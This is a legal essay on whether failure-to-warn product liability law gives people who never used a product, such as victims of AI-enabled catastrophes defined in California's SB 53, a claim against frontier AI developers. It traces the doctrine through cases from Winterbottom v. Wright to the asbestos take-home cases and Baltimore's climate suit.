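# Warning people who do not use the product: failure-to-warn law and catastrophic risk from frontier AI

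## What a failure-to-warn claim is, and where frontier AI does not fit it

Under product liability law, makers and sellers pay for harm that their products cause. In a failure-to-warn claim, which is one kind of product liability claim, the injured person argues that a product was unsafe, or its maker careless, because a needed warning or instruction was missing or inadequate. A typical case concerns a medicine whose leaflet omits a side effect, or a solvent whose label does not mention that the vapour can catch fire. In such cases, the person who needed the warning had the product, and the maker could have supplied the warning with it.

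In the United States, failure-to-warn law is mostly state law, much of it made by judges, who built it around users, the people who buy, operate or consume a product. The legal position of non-users, whom a product may harm although they neither bought nor used it, is much less certain. That uncertainty matters a good deal for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, because the worst possible outcomes involving such a model would hurt people whether or not they had used it.

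### Carelessness and defects

An injured person can usually sue a manufacturer on one of two grounds. One is negligence, the ordinary law of carelessness, where the claimant must establish duty, breach, injury and causation. A duty is a legal obligation of care that the defendant owes to a particular person or class of people. Breach is a failure to take that care, and causation ties the failure to the injury. Duty comes first, and a defendant who owed the claimant none is not liable in negligence, however careless it was. In *Biller v. Allis Chalmers Manufacturing Co* (1962), for example, a worker sued the maker of a tractor that his employer had bought. Before considering breach or injury, the Illinois Appellate Court had to decide whether the maker owed any duty, and whether the worker belonged to the class of people to whom the maker owed it.

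The other way is strict liability, under which the maker's care is beside the point and the claimant must show that the product was defective. CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, a chapter of a torts casebook, sets out three kinds of defect, and courts have widely adopted the list. Take a power mower that throws a piece of metal into someone's leg:

- If this one mower left the factory without the deflector plate that its plans call for, it has a manufacturing defect, a departure from the intended design.
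- If the whole model line has no deflector, and a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger, it has a design defect.
- If the maker never told anyone to keep people away from the discharge side, and a reasonable instruction would have reduced the danger, it has a warning defect.

These categories can affect the outcome of a case. In a 2007 Texas case that CALI reprints, a jury had awarded a truck owner $215,380 against Ford. The state's supreme court ordered a new trial because nobody had asked the jury whether the part in question departed from Ford's specifications.

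The mower in the example could as easily injure a neighbour's leg as the user's. Whether the neighbour can sue depends on whether the manufacturer owes them a duty, and for a long time it owed them none.

### The fall of privity

Courts once required privity of contract, so only someone who had contracted with the maker or supplier could sue over a defective product. The leading case is the Court of Exchequer's *Winterbottom v. Wright* (1842). A mail-coach with hidden defects broke down and lamed its driver for life, and he sued the contractor who had promised the Postmaster-General to keep the coach safe. He lost because the promise was not made to him. The contractor's lawyer had warned that, on the driver's theory, everyone hurt in a recent accident on the Versailles railway could sue the maker of the defective axle. Lord Abinger, one of the judges, feared claims from "any person passing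 along the road". American courts adopted the rule. *Products Liability in Indiana*, a 1973 law review note, describes an 1896 decision that a builder owed nothing to a pedestrian killed by his defective wall, because the owner had already taken over the building. New York's highest court broke with privity in *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916), reprinted in Open Casebook's *Products Liability*. Donald MacPherson had bought his Buick from a dealer, and he was thrown out when a wooden wheel crumbled. Judge Benjamin Cardozo held that a manufacturer who knows that its product will probably be dangerous if badly made, and that people other than the buyer will use it, must make it carefully "irrespective of contract". Other states followed at different times, and Indiana did not fully abandon privity in negligence cases until 1964.

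MacPherson was a user, though, and Cardozo reasoned mostly about users, noting that the car had seats for three and that a dealer buys in order to resell. He added that "the proximity or remoteness of the relation is a factor to be considered." The end of privity meant that claimants no longer needed a contract with the maker, but it did not settle how far beyond users the maker's duty extends. The judges of 1842 had feared endless claimants in a case about a mail-coach, and that fear persisted.

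### The three texts that courts work from

American courts rely on the Restatements when they decide failure-to-warn cases. A Restatement is a summary of legal principles that the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, drafts and publishes. As LSU Law explains, it has no legal force unless a state's courts or legislature adopt it. According to CALI, the vast majority of states have adopted § 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, the strict liability rule. Virginia had not when the federal court for the Eastern District of Virginia decided *Richmond, Fredericksburg & Potomac Ry. Co. v. Davis Ind. Inc* (1992), and the judge dismissed a § 402A claim over air conditioners for that reason alone. Anyone judging a real claim therefore has to find out first which text the state follows.

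Section 388 of the Restatement (Second), published in 1965, is the negligence rule for warnings. It covers anyone who supplies a chattel (a movable object) for another to use. Such a supplier is liable to the people it should expect to use the object "or to be endangered by its probable use", if three conditions hold:

- the supplier knows or has reason to know that the object is likely to be dangerous for its intended use;
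- it has no reason to believe that the users will realise this;
- it fails to take reasonable care to inform them.

Many claims fail because of the condition about what users will realise. In *Mele v. Turner* (1986), for instance, the Washington Supreme Court ruled against the plaintiff because the danger of the lawn mower was obvious and he already knew of it.

The phrase about endangered people in § 388 is the most promising wording for a non-user in any of the texts. Read literally, however, the section requires the supplier to inform only those "for whose use the chattel is supplied". An endangered neighbour can therefore sue because nobody warned the person mowing, but § 388 does not clearly entitle the neighbour to a warning of his own.

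The 1965 drafters had at least widened the class of people covered. The first Restatement, which the Ohio Court of Appeals (1937) applied, covered people whom the supplier should expect "to be in the vicinity of its probable use". That test depends on physical distance, but a product can endanger people who are far away. Some jurisdictions still use the older idea. New Mexico's standard jury instruction, in NMOneSource's *Duty of the supplier*, extends a supplier's duty to people who can reasonably be expected to be in the vicinity during use. An optional passage continues the duty after the sale if the supplier later learns of a risk.

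Section 402A, from the same 1965 Restatement, makes a commercial seller strictly liable for a product in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous to the user or consumer". The seller is liable even if it took all possible care and the injured person bought nothing from it. But the liability runs to "the ultimate user or consumer", and the drafters deliberately took no position on anyone else. *Special Liability of Seller of Product for Physical Harm* (Open Textbooks for Hong Kong, 2016) reproduces a 1975 case in which Kentucky's highest court paraphrased the drafters' explanation in comment o. According to that paraphrase, they stopped at users and consumers because casual bystanders do not have the same reasons to expect protection as a consumer who buys a marketed product, and because the public pressure for strict liability had come from consumers. The drafters conceded that there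 might be no essential reason to leave bystanders out, and the Kentucky court extended strict liability to bystanders whose injury was reasonably foreseeable.

The Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability was published in 1998 and supersedes § 402A, according to the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*. Under § 2(c), a product is defective when reasonable instructions or warnings could have reduced or avoided its foreseeable risks of harm, and their omission "renders the product not reasonably safe". Section 1 makes the seller liable for harm "to persons or property" and does not mention users. On its face, the newest text is therefore the most open to non-users, but it is vague about what the seller should have done. Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, reports that § 2(c) has given courts and commentators trouble ever since, and that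 two of the Restatement's drafters, James Henderson and Aaron Twerski, now want claimants to propose a "reasonable alternative warning", much as they must already propose an alternative design. A claimant would then have to supply the words the maker should have used, and a non-user would presumably also have to explain how those words would have reached him.

### Would anyone have followed the warning?

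A plaintiff who shows a duty and an inadequate warning must still prove causation. Under the traditional rule, as Daniel describes it in *Guide to defeating the heeding presumption in failure-to-warn cases*, the plaintiff has to show that he would have read and heeded a proper warning and so escaped the injury. This is awkward to prove because it never happened, and the main witness is the plaintiff, who stands to gain from the claim. In *Technical Chemical Company v. Jacobs*, a 1972 Texas case, the maker took advantage of this difficulty by arguing that a better label would have changed nothing because Jacobs would not have read it.

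Many courts deal with the difficulty through the heeding presumption. ALFA International's *What is the “Heeding Presumption” in Products Liability Warnings Cases?* explains that once the plaintiff produces evidence that the warning was inadequate, the court presumes that he would have followed an adequate one, and the defendant must then bring evidence that the plaintiff would not have. The presumption grew out of comment j to § 402A, which lets a seller who has given a warning assume that people will read and heed it, and courts came to apply the same assumption in the plaintiff's favor.

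Whether they should have done so is disputed. *Inadequate Product Warnings and Causation*, written while the Third Restatement was in draft, reports that most courts then presumed causation, and argues that without the presumption sellers would have too little reason to warn about risks they cannot remove. Bexis (2014), a blogger who sides with manufacturers, points out that the drafters of the Third Restatement called comment j's language "unfortunate" and advised against following it. Alabama has no heeding presumption, so a plaintiff there needs substantial evidence that he would have read and heeded the warning and that it would have prevented the accident.

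Even where the presumption exists, it helps a non-user less. A court can easily assume that a worker would have read the label on the drum in front of him, but it is much harder to assume that a stranger in another city would have seen a warning about a product he did not own. The stranger must still show that he could have done something useful in response.

### People who never saw the label

Frontier AI developers publish something like a label, the system card, which comes out with a new model and describes what the model can do, how the developer tested it and what risks the tests found. Anyone can read it on the developer's website, but in practice the readers are customers, researchers, journalists and officials. The usage rules and warnings inside the product reach only its users. A large cyberattack on a hospital network, a pandemic started by an engineered pathogen, or a loss of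 control (an AI system acting in ways that nobody can direct or stop) would harm people who had seen neither the card nor the warnings.

California has put a definition of such events into law. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually known as SB 53, on 29 September 2025, and Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm, gives its effective date as 1 January 2026. In the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will materially contribute to either of two outcomes:

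- the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people;
- more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property.

The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it;
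- evades the control of its developer or user.

A "frontier model" is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Legislators chose the casualty figure and changed it during drafting. It was more than 100 people in an earlier version, according to the California Assembly's analysis.

The definition excludes risks from information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than an AI model of this kind, risks from lawful federal activity, and harm caused by a model in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. It covers a cyberattack only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight, even though legislators listed "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking" among their worries in the act's findings. An attack in which a criminal closely directs the model therefore seems to fall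 outside the definition, however large the damage.

SB 53 attaches disclosure and reporting duties to this definition, and the Attorney General enforces them through civil penalties. The definition does not by itself make a developer owe a warning to any particular person. An injured non-user who claimed that the developer owed one would have to rely on the older texts, which fit the catastrophes on California's list badly. Section 388 covers harm from the use of an object in the manner, and by the kind of person, for which the supplier provided it. Someone who builds a weapon in violation of the developer's terms of use hardly meets that description, and in a loss of control there may be no user at all. Section 402A and § 2(c) both require a sale or some other distribution. California's definition also covers development, storage and a developer's own use, so it includes harm a model causes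 before anyone outside the company has bought or used it, when there is not yet a customer to warn.

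## Deciding what a warning is for: reducing risk or informing a choice

Whether a non-user should get a warning depends a good deal on what they could do with it. Comment i to § 2 of the Restatement (Third), the drafters' explanatory note on warnings, identifies two purposes. A risk-reduction warning lets the recipient lower the danger by acting differently. An informed-choice warning lets the recipient accept or refuse a danger that careful use cannot remove. The comment explains both purposes mainly in terms of users and consumers, but adds that a seller may also have to warn others if a reasonable seller would know that they could reduce or avoid the harm.

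This addition helps non-users more than anything else in the comment, because it depends on what a person can do and not on whether he owns or uses the product. It does not help a non-user who cannot act. The people who can act may not be the people in danger, so a seller might protect a non-user by warning someone else. The American Law Institute reports that the Utah Supreme Court cited the same comment when it adopted "reasonableness in the circumstances" as the test of whether a supplier must warn the ultimate user directly or may rely on an intermediary to do so.

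### Warnings that change what people do

In *Sills v. Massey-Ferguson* (1969), a power mower ran over a bolt and threw it 150 feet into the plaintiff's jaw. The federal court in Indiana thought that the maker's duty to warn extended to bystanders, but that warning them was practically impossible. It therefore allowed the maker to meet the duty by giving safety precautions to the person mowing, according to Bressler's 1983 law review note, *The Warning Claim in an Arizona Products Liability Action*. This makes practical sense because the person mowing can clear the lawn first or wait until the street is empty, while someone 150 feet away could only stay indoors whenever a neighbour mowed.

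A warning can be worth giving even when the precaution is very small. Mark Geistfeld's *Inadequate Product Warnings and Causation* describes a study of a caustic drain opener. Wearing rubber gloves cut the risk of a hand burn serious enough to need medical treatment by about 6 in 100,000. Once people knew of the risk, 82% said they would wear gloves, although they valued avoiding the inconvenience at 17 cents a bottle. If the risk figure is also per bottle, gloves are worth wearing when a serious burn costs more than about $2,800. Geistfeld argues that the seller would still prefer not to warn, because the warning makes the product seem up to 17 cents more expensive.

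Courts weigh the probability and seriousness of the harm against the cost of the precaution. Bressler notes that adding a few words to a label costs the maker so little that the balance almost always favours a warning.

James Henderson and Aaron Twerski criticised the results of this approach in a 1990 article, *Doctrinal Collapse in Products Liability*. According to *Inadequate Product Warnings and Causation*, they argued that judges and juries routinely find a warning inadequate because it did not mention, or did not sufficiently stress, the particular risk that injured the plaintiff. After an accident, someone can always think of one more sentence that might have helped. Sellers respond by warning about everything, and people stop reading. Twerski and three co-authors had argued in 1976 that warnings work best when makers use them selectively, so courts should consider whether a warning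 would be effective as well as how little it costs to print.

Geistfeld accepts that reading disclosures takes effort but thinks juries can account for this. His test is whether the average consumer would want the disclosure, given how likely she is to be unaware of the risk and how much she would benefit from learning about it. If 99% of consumers understand a risk, it usually takes less effort overall for the other 1% to learn about it elsewhere than for everyone to read about it.

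The test is hard to pass for a warning to the general public. The average person may know nothing about the risk, but she can also do very little about it, so reading the warning mostly wastes her time. Henderson and Twerski's objection is therefore stronger against public warnings than against the product labels they had in mind.

### Warnings about risks that care cannot remove

In the Ninth Circuit's *Davis v. Wyeth Laboratories, Inc.* (1968), the plaintiff could not have made the product safer. Glynn Davis, a healthy man of 39, took Wyeth's oral polio vaccine at a mass clinic in West Yellowstone, Montana, in March 1963. Within thirty days he had symptoms of polio, and he remained paralysed from the waist down. The vaccine contained live virus, and Wyeth had made this batch as intended.

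Six months earlier, the Surgeon General had reported a risk of less than one case per million doses, concentrated among adults. His advisers recommended keeping this type of vaccine for children and for adults at high risk. Wyeth included extracts from the report with every hundred-dose bottle, but the pharmacist who gave the vaccine in West Yellowstone did not read them. The posters mentioned no risk, and the advertising persuaded Davis that taking part was his civic duty.

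Wyeth argued that a risk below one in a million was too small to be unreasonable. Judge Merrill, writing for the majority, rejected this "purely statistical point of view". He held that a maker must warn when the seriousness and likelihood of the harm, weighed against the benefit, call for a "true choice judgment, medical or personal". He thought Davis had faced such a choice. Health officials expected about 0.9 natural cases per million people over twenty in 1962, so taking the vaccine looked about as risky as refusing it.

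Friedman, in *Can Judges be Criminally Negligent?*, points out that the argument depended on whether Davis, if warned, might reasonably have refused the vaccine. The court's arithmetic on that issue is weak because it compared the risk of a single dose with the natural risk for a single year, although the protection lasts much longer. If the natural rate had stayed at 0.9 per million, twenty unvaccinated years would have carried a risk of about 18 in a million. Wyeth's claim that a sensible person would have taken the vaccine was therefore stronger than the court allowed.

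The more durable part of the opinion concerns who should make the choice. With most prescription drugs, a doctor weighs the risks for a particular patient, so warning the doctor is enough. Nobody did this for Davis. The local medical society had decided that the campaign was in the public interest, but the court held that neither the manufacturer nor its immediate purchaser could choose "for all comers". Wyeth had to warn the people taking the vaccine or make sure that somebody else did, for example by posters, advertisements, spoken warnings or a form to sign. Judge Hamlin dissented, pointing out that Wyeth had brought the Surgeon General's report to the society's attention and that the society had then decided to go ahead. The majority ordered a new trial, where the jury would also have to decide whether the vaccine had caused Davis's polio.

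### Why both purposes favour users

A user controls the product, and the maker can reach the user through it. FindLaw's *Legally Adequate Warning Labels* points out that a label fixed to a product stays with it when it changes hands, and may also warn non-users. But only non-users who are close enough can read the label. A user can also decline the product, which is the main reason an informed-choice warning is useful.

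Geistfeld's *Inadequate Product Warnings and Causation* gives the example of an apartment dweller who wants to use an outdoor gas grill indoors. She can put up with the smoke, but she may not know that a gas leak in a closed room can cause an explosion. If the seller tells her, she will probably not buy the grill. Suppose she understands the danger and buys it anyway because she loves barbecue. Her neighbour on the other side of the wall faces much of the same danger but gets no benefit from the grill. He could not avoid the risk by declining to buy it, because her informed choice imposed the risk on him.

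Vaccines have similar effects on third parties. The Surgeon General's advisers wanted children vaccinated partly because children were the main spreaders of polio, so a family that refused could leave other people exposed. Accepting a live vaccine could also endanger someone else. In a later Fifth Circuit case, there was testimony that a mother changing her baby's nappies was particularly likely to catch the disease. Either choice can therefore affect other people, but *Davis* protects only the person making it.

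The law has reasons for giving users this choice. Richard Ausness, a products liability scholar, lists personal autonomy and consumer choice among the interests that sometimes prevail over safety. Geistfeld goes further in *The Value of Consumer Choice in Products Liability* (2009), arguing that consumer choice explains the important limits of strict liability, including the rule on assumed risks. A consumer who knows about a danger and buys the product anyway gets what he expected, so he has a weak complaint if the danger materialises.

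The argument does not apply to a bystander, who expected nothing from the product and agreed to nothing. It is weakest where a product protects its buyer by moving danger onto other people. An informed buyer may want a very heavy car because the other driver will fare worse in a collision. Consumers' expectations of the car do not determine whether they should have been able to choose one that endangers other drivers. Ordinary negligence law is better suited to that complaint because it can take account of the risk to everyone. In *Elmore v. American Motors*, the California Supreme Court reasoned that bystanders need more protection than buyers, who can at least inspect the goods. Whether anyone may impose such a risk without consent is also an ethical question, which a warning label does not resolve.

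The same difficulty arises with AI. Geistfeld (2026), in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, proposes that courts ask whether an AI safety guardrail performed more dangerously than consumers would expect. Consumers who have been adequately warned about inherent dangers do not expect the removal of all risk, so a harmful output is not automatically a malfunction. This seems fair to a customer who read the warning, but less fair to a hospital patient whose records disappear in an attack that somebody else's model carried out. His claim could depend on the expectations of the developer's customers, which were lowered by a warning he never saw.

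Non-users also have trouble proving causation. *Inadequate Product Warnings and Causation* quotes a 1995 draft of the Third Restatement, which provided that a missing warning is not the legal cause of harm to someone who would have used the product anyway. A user can answer that he would have refused the product if warned, but a non-user must point to some other step he would have taken, such as leaving the area or disconnecting a computer.

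### Putting numbers on the benefit

A simple formula gives the value of a risk-reduction warning:

> **benefit = people reached × share who notice × share able and willing to act × risk avoided × loss − cost of warning**

"Risk avoided" is the reduction in the chance of harm for each person who acts, and "loss" is the monetary value of harm to one person. The cost of the warning should include the time people spend reading it, for the reason Geistfeld gives.

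The table compares a warning to 10,000 users with a public warning to 10 million non-users. All the numbers are invented.

| | Users | Non-users |
|---|---:|---:|
| People reached | 10,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Share who notice | 50% | 10% |
| Share of those able and willing to act | 80% | 0.1% |
| People who act | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| Risk avoided by each | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Loss per person harmed | $5 million | $5 million |
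| Expected loss avoided | $2 million | $500,000 |
| Cost, including $1 of each reader's time | $50,000 | $2 million |
| **Benefit** | **$1.95 million** | **−$1.5 million** |

The public warning reaches a thousand times as many people as the user warning but does more harm than good, because almost nobody who notices it can do anything. This result is sensitive to the share who can act. Each additional 0.1 percentage point in that share adds $500,000 to the warning's value. The public warning breaks even at 0.4%, overtakes the user warning at just under 0.8%, and is worth $23 million at 5%. A maker can warn both audiences, so the break-even figure matters more than the comparison with the user warning.

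The result depends heavily on how much risk each non-user faces and how many people each one can protect. Someone far from a product usually faces less danger from it than the user does. If acting removed a risk of only 1 in a million for each non-user, the public warning would not break even until 40% of those who noticed it could act. But some non-users can protect many other people. If each of the 1,000 who act also protected nine others to the same degree, the expected loss avoided would be $5 million, and the warning would be worth a net $3 million even though only 0.1% of readers could act. A maker that could find those 1,000 people and write to them directly would also save most of the $2 million cost. For most hazards, this is probably better than trying to reach the whole public.

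The formula leaves out the user's choice, which the court protected in *Davis*. By the court's own figures, refusing the vaccine would have lowered Davis's overall risk by almost nothing, so the warning had almost no value as risk reduction, but he was still entitled to it. Footnote 16 of the Ninth Circuit opinion cites an earlier case about a deodorant that endangered only a minuscule number of users, in which the court had said that duties to warn are "not, in all cases, measured by quantitative standards". A user can therefore claim a warning that the formula would not require, because he has a choice to make. A non-user with no choice to make and no useful precaution to take cannot claim one on either ground.

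### Choosing through politics

Non-users cannot decline a product individually, but they could press a legislature to restrict it or persuade a smaller body to stop using it. A public warning might therefore inform a collective choice even when no reader can do anything useful alone.

In 2003, a batted ball killed Brandon Patch, a young baseball player, during a game in Helena, Montana. The batter was using an aluminium bat, which sends the ball off faster than a wooden one. Claims Journal's *Montana Supreme Court Rejects Louisville Slugger Appeal* (2011) reports that the state's highest court upheld an $850,000 verdict against the bat's maker and said that warning only the batter was inadequate, because the risk extended to other players. According to Insurance Journal's *Montana Supreme Court Rules in Aluminum Baseball Bat Case* (2011), Patch's team had not played a game with aluminium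 bats since his death. His parents also asked the Montana legislature for a law, but did not get one.

The team's refusal shows that a small group can act on a risk once it knows about it. But baseball players are unusually well placed to do so because they can decline to play. According to Justice Rice's concurrence in the Montana Supreme Court's *Patch v. Hillerich & Bradsby Co*, the court treated all the players as "users or consumers". People who live near a data centre, or who depend on a hospital's computers, have no comparable way to avoid the risk.

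Tort law offers some support for counting political choice. The wording of § 2(c) does not require that a single reader be able to reduce the risk alone. Comment i allows for warnings to people other than users, and a regulator can reduce a risk. Incentives are another reason to count political choice. Geistfeld shows that sellers profit when buyers underestimate a danger and so have a reason to keep quiet. A company whose product endangers outsiders may have a similar reason, since a public unaware of the danger will not ask for restrictions.

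The arguments on the other side are stronger. An injured person would have to prove that a warning would have persuaded enough voters, that the legislature would have acted, and that the new rule would have taken effect in time to prevent the injury. The Patches did not get their law even after a player died. The heeding presumption would hardly help, since assuming that a legislature would have passed a bill is a much larger step than assuming that a person would have heeded a warning.

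Duty would also be hard to establish, because almost everyone has a political interest in a dangerous technology, and courts have long worried about duties owed to an unlimited number of claimants. *Davis* is also weak support for collective choice, since the court refused to let a medical society's view of the public interest replace each person's own decision. A majority vote has more authority than a medical society, but it still exposes the people who lost the vote to a risk they did not accept.

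If the formula counts voting as a way to act on a warning, nearly every adult can act, but each person can avoid almost no risk by doing so. Voting reduces the risk only if many people act together, and a court deciding one person's claim has no good way to credit that person with a share of the benefit. A legislature, by contrast, can order a company to publish information about a risk, as California did in SB 53, without having to show that any particular reader would have escaped harm.

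## Testing for a duty to non-users: why courts mostly refuse

A legislature can order a warning for everyone, but a judge has to decide whether the defendant owed one to the particular person who is suing. Duty is a question for the judge and not the jury, so a company can lose the trial and still win the case. No formula settles it. When a non-user complains that nobody warned him, courts usually ask some or all of these questions:

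- Could the defendant have foreseen harm to someone in his position?
- Did the two have any relationship with each other?
- Could a warning have reached him?
- Would it have done any good?
- Can the court draw a line around the people who may sue?

Many of the leading cases concern take-home exposure, where a worker carries a toxic substance home on his clothes and someone in his household falls ill. Few non-users are more sympathetic claimants, because the product itself injured them, often fatally, and they lived with someone the maker could have warned. If courts reject their claims, they will probably also reject a claim by a stranger in another city.

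### The granddaughter who washed the clothes

Jocelyn Farrar lived in her grandparents' house from infancy until she married in 1974. Her grandfather, John Hentgen, a construction mechanic, spent six or seven months in 1968–69 insulating pipes at the Forrestal Building in Washington. He worked close to people sanding a Georgia-Pacific joint compound that then contained asbestos. He never used the compound, but the dust settled on him. He kept his work clothes in his car during the week and took them home at the end of the week. Farrar, then a teenager, and her sister shook them out, washed them and swept the dust off the floor.

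In 2008 doctors diagnosed Farrar with mesothelioma, a cancer strongly linked to asbestos. She sued more than thirty companies and, after a two-week trial, won a judgment of over $5 million against Georgia-Pacific. An intermediate court upheld the judgment, but Maryland's highest court overturned it in an opinion by Judge Wilner, *Georgia Pacific, LLC, f/k/a Georgia-Pacific Corporation v. Farrar* (2013).

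Georgia-Pacific accepted that it owed a warning to people working near its compound, but argued that the duty stopped there and called Farrar the "bystander of a bystander". Farrar relied on § 388 of the Restatement (Second), which refers to people whom a product's probable use will endanger. Wilner agreed that § 388 stated the general standard, but he did not think it settled whether Georgia-Pacific owed Farrar a warning. He wrote that foreseeability might be the most important consideration, but that a court also had to weigh others, including the relationship between the parties and whether a warning was practicable.

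The evidence on foreseeability was that the danger of household dust became widely known only in June 1972, when the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace regulator, told employers to provide changing rooms and safe laundering for workers exposed to high levels of asbestos. Wilner also reasoned that even if Georgia-Pacific should have foreseen the danger in 1968, the company had no practical way to prevent it with a warning.

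He gave two reasons. One was that the company could not have reached her. Hundreds or thousands of firms made or supplied asbestos products, and "in an era before home computers and social media" he could not see how they would have directly warned relatives they had no connection with. The best suggestion from Farrar's lawyers was that Georgia-Pacific could "spread the word" through distributors, landowners, contractors and union officials.

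The other reason was that a warning would not have helped. "What were the workers to do?" Wilner asked. Nothing in the record suggested that Hentgen's employers gave him protective clothing, a changing room or a laundry, and leaving the clothes in the car all week had not been enough. A duty that nobody could carry out, or that would have no practical effect, "would be poor public policy indeed".

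This second reason has a gap, because Wilner asked what the workers could have done but not what Farrar could have done. A teenager who knew the dust might kill her could have refused to shake it out indoors, or her family could have kept the clothes out of the house. Presumably Wilner passed over this because he had already concluded that no warning could have reached her. If so, his view that a warning would have been useless depends partly on his view that it was impossible to deliver.

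Farrar lost, but not because of the number of possible claimants. Georgia-Pacific had asked whether it would also have to warn the worker's bus driver, other drinkers in a bar and a grocery store cashier. The most useful sentence in the opinion for a non-user is Wilner's reply, in a footnote, that the case was only about household members, "who constitute an identifiable class of individuals."

### Warning the worker instead

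*Farrar* concerned the 1960s, so it seemed to leave room for claims about later years. After June 1972, makers of asbestos products could not easily claim ignorance of household dust, and a worker who knew about the dust could demand that his employer wash his clothes. Concetta Schatz's family made this argument, but Judge Beachley, writing for Maryland's intermediate appeals court, rejected it in November 2018 in *Estate of Concetta Schatz, et al. v. John Crane, Inc*.

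Concetta Schatz's husband, William, was a mechanic at a Baltimore power station until the 1980s. Each boiler had about 200 doors, and part of his job was to replace the seals around them. The John Crane rope he used was 60% asbestos until 1985 and gave off dust when he cut it. Concetta shook out and washed his clothes about every other day. She died of mesothelioma in 2015.

Her family argued that if John Crane had warned William, he could have complained to the state's workplace regulator and forced his employer to launder the clothes safely. Beachley rejected this argument. He said the danger might well have been foreseeable by 1972, but he followed *Farrar* in giving more weight to the other considerations. The possibility of warning her husband did not count, because a warning had to be feasible for Concetta herself, and the company had no relationship with her. He cited two Maryland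 cases outside product liability in support. In one, a doctor owed no duty to his patient's wife after an unsuccessful vasectomy. In the other, an employer owed no duty to the wife of a laboratory worker who had caught HIV at work and infected her. Beachley also declined to read Wilner's footnote as giving household members a right to a warning.

Finally, he found no evidence that a warning would have worked. William had testified by deposition, but in the part the jury heard, he did not say what he would have done to protect his wife. The family asked the court to presume that he would have gone to his employer and then to the regulator, in effect extending the heeding presumption to him. Beachley thought this was irrelevant because the duty in question was to Concetta.

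The missing evidence is an ordinary weakness that a better-prepared claimant could avoid. The refusal to count a warning through the husband is harder to defend. In *Sills*, the lawn-mower case, the maker could warn the person mowing instead of bystanders because it had no practical way to warn bystanders. Under Beachley's approach, the same impracticality defeats the claim. A non-user has to show that the maker could have warned her directly, but most of the makers she would want to sue don't know she exists.

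Georgia's highest court had already reached a similar result in 2016, in *CertainTeed Corporation v. Fletcher* (reproduced on FindLaw). Marcella Fletcher blamed her mesothelioma on years of washing her father's clothes. He had worked with asbestos water pipes that CertainTeed made. An intermediate court held that a jury could find a duty to warn her, because her father might have taken precautions if the pipes had carried a warning.

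Justice Hunstein objected that this based a legal duty on the facts of one family. The safety of people at home would depend on the worker, and some workers would not protect their relatives. She also doubted that the duty could be limited to relatives. It would have to cover anyone who came into contact with the clothing, and "the mechanism and scope of such warnings would be endless". She quoted an earlier Georgia decision against an employee's family, in which the court feared "an almost infinite universe of potential plaintiffs".

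The argument that workers are unreliable would also defeat the duty to warn users, since some users ignore every label, yet courts do not excuse makers from printing labels on that account. Hunstein's reasoning is also in tension with Beachley's. Schatz's family lost in Maryland partly because nobody had proved that the worker would have acted on a warning, but such proof would not have created a duty in Georgia, because the court there refused to base one on what a particular worker might have done.

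Georgia may still allow a non-user to sue over a failure to warn the product's user. Justice Melton, who agreed with the result, pointed out that Fletcher had claimed a warning was owed to her and people like her, and that the court had not decided whether she could sue over an injury caused by CertainTeed's failure to warn her *father*. He cited a federal case that allowed a swimmer to argue that poor warnings to a jet ski's operator had led to the swimmer's injury. A Georgia claimant should therefore plead the failure to warn the user as well as the failure to warn her. In Maryland, *Schatz* appears to bar claims based on the failure to warn the user.

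### A duty to the whole world

Courts' fear of endless claimants is clearest in cases where the injured person had no link to the user. In *Gourdine v. Crews* (2008), a driver taking a combination of insulin medicines had a bad reaction at the wheel and killed another motorist. The motorist's widow sued the drug's maker. According to Watts (2026), in *Quinn v. Ge*, she argued that the company owed her husband a duty to warn the driver about driving after taking the medicines together. Maryland's highest court found no duty because the company had never had any contact with her husband. The court said that holding otherwise would create a duty to "an indeterminate class of people".

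This argument confuses the number of people a company must warn with the number who may sue it. The widow wanted the company to warn its own patients, whom it already supplied with information, not every motorist in Maryland. A patient who knew about the reaction could have stayed off the road. The warning was highly feasible. Only the group of possible claimants was indeterminate, and most of them would never be hurt.

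The court's worry was still reasonable. A company that owes a duty to everyone on the road cannot know in advance to whom it will be liable, and a judge who recognises the duty in one case has to apply it in the next. Maryland's court had been just as unwilling in *Valentine v. On Target* (1999), where it held that a gun dealer owed the public no duty to guard against the theft of its handguns and their use by criminals. It reasoned that the dealer could not owe everyone a duty to protect them from third parties.

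The widest claim so far came from Baltimore and two other local governments. They sued 26 oil and gas companies for the costs of climate change, arguing in part that the companies should have warned the public about their fuels. In March 2026, Justice Booth rejected the proposed duty in *Mayor & City Council of Baltimore v. B.P. P.L.C* as one "to warn the entire human race".

Booth's ruling on warnings was only a fallback, because the court had already held that federal law barred the claims. Chief Justice Fader thought it should have stopped there. The Climate Litigation Database's *Mayor & City Council of Baltimore v. BP p.l.c* records that one dissenting justice would have let the negligent failure-to-warn claim go ahead. Justice Watts also disagreed with the majority about federal law, but thought the warning claims failed under Maryland law.

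Justice Gould added a reason specific to climate change. He wrote that no single sale of fuel creates a foreseeable risk to any identifiable person, because the harm comes only from the world's combined consumption over generations. That reason would not help a frontier AI developer whose model had materially contributed to a single attack or outbreak, which is the kind of event that California's definition of catastrophic risk covers. Booth's objection might help the developer a good deal. A pandemic threatens nearly everyone, so a duty to warn those it threatens looks very much like a duty to warn the human race.

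### Asking for a safer product

Non-users have done better when they sue over the product itself rather than the warning. In *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), the drive shaft of a station wagon came loose, and the car swerved into oncoming traffic and hit another vehicle, killing its driver. The trial judge ended the case after the plaintiffs presented their evidence, but the California Supreme Court reversed and held that a bystander could sue both the manufacturer and the retailer in strict liability.

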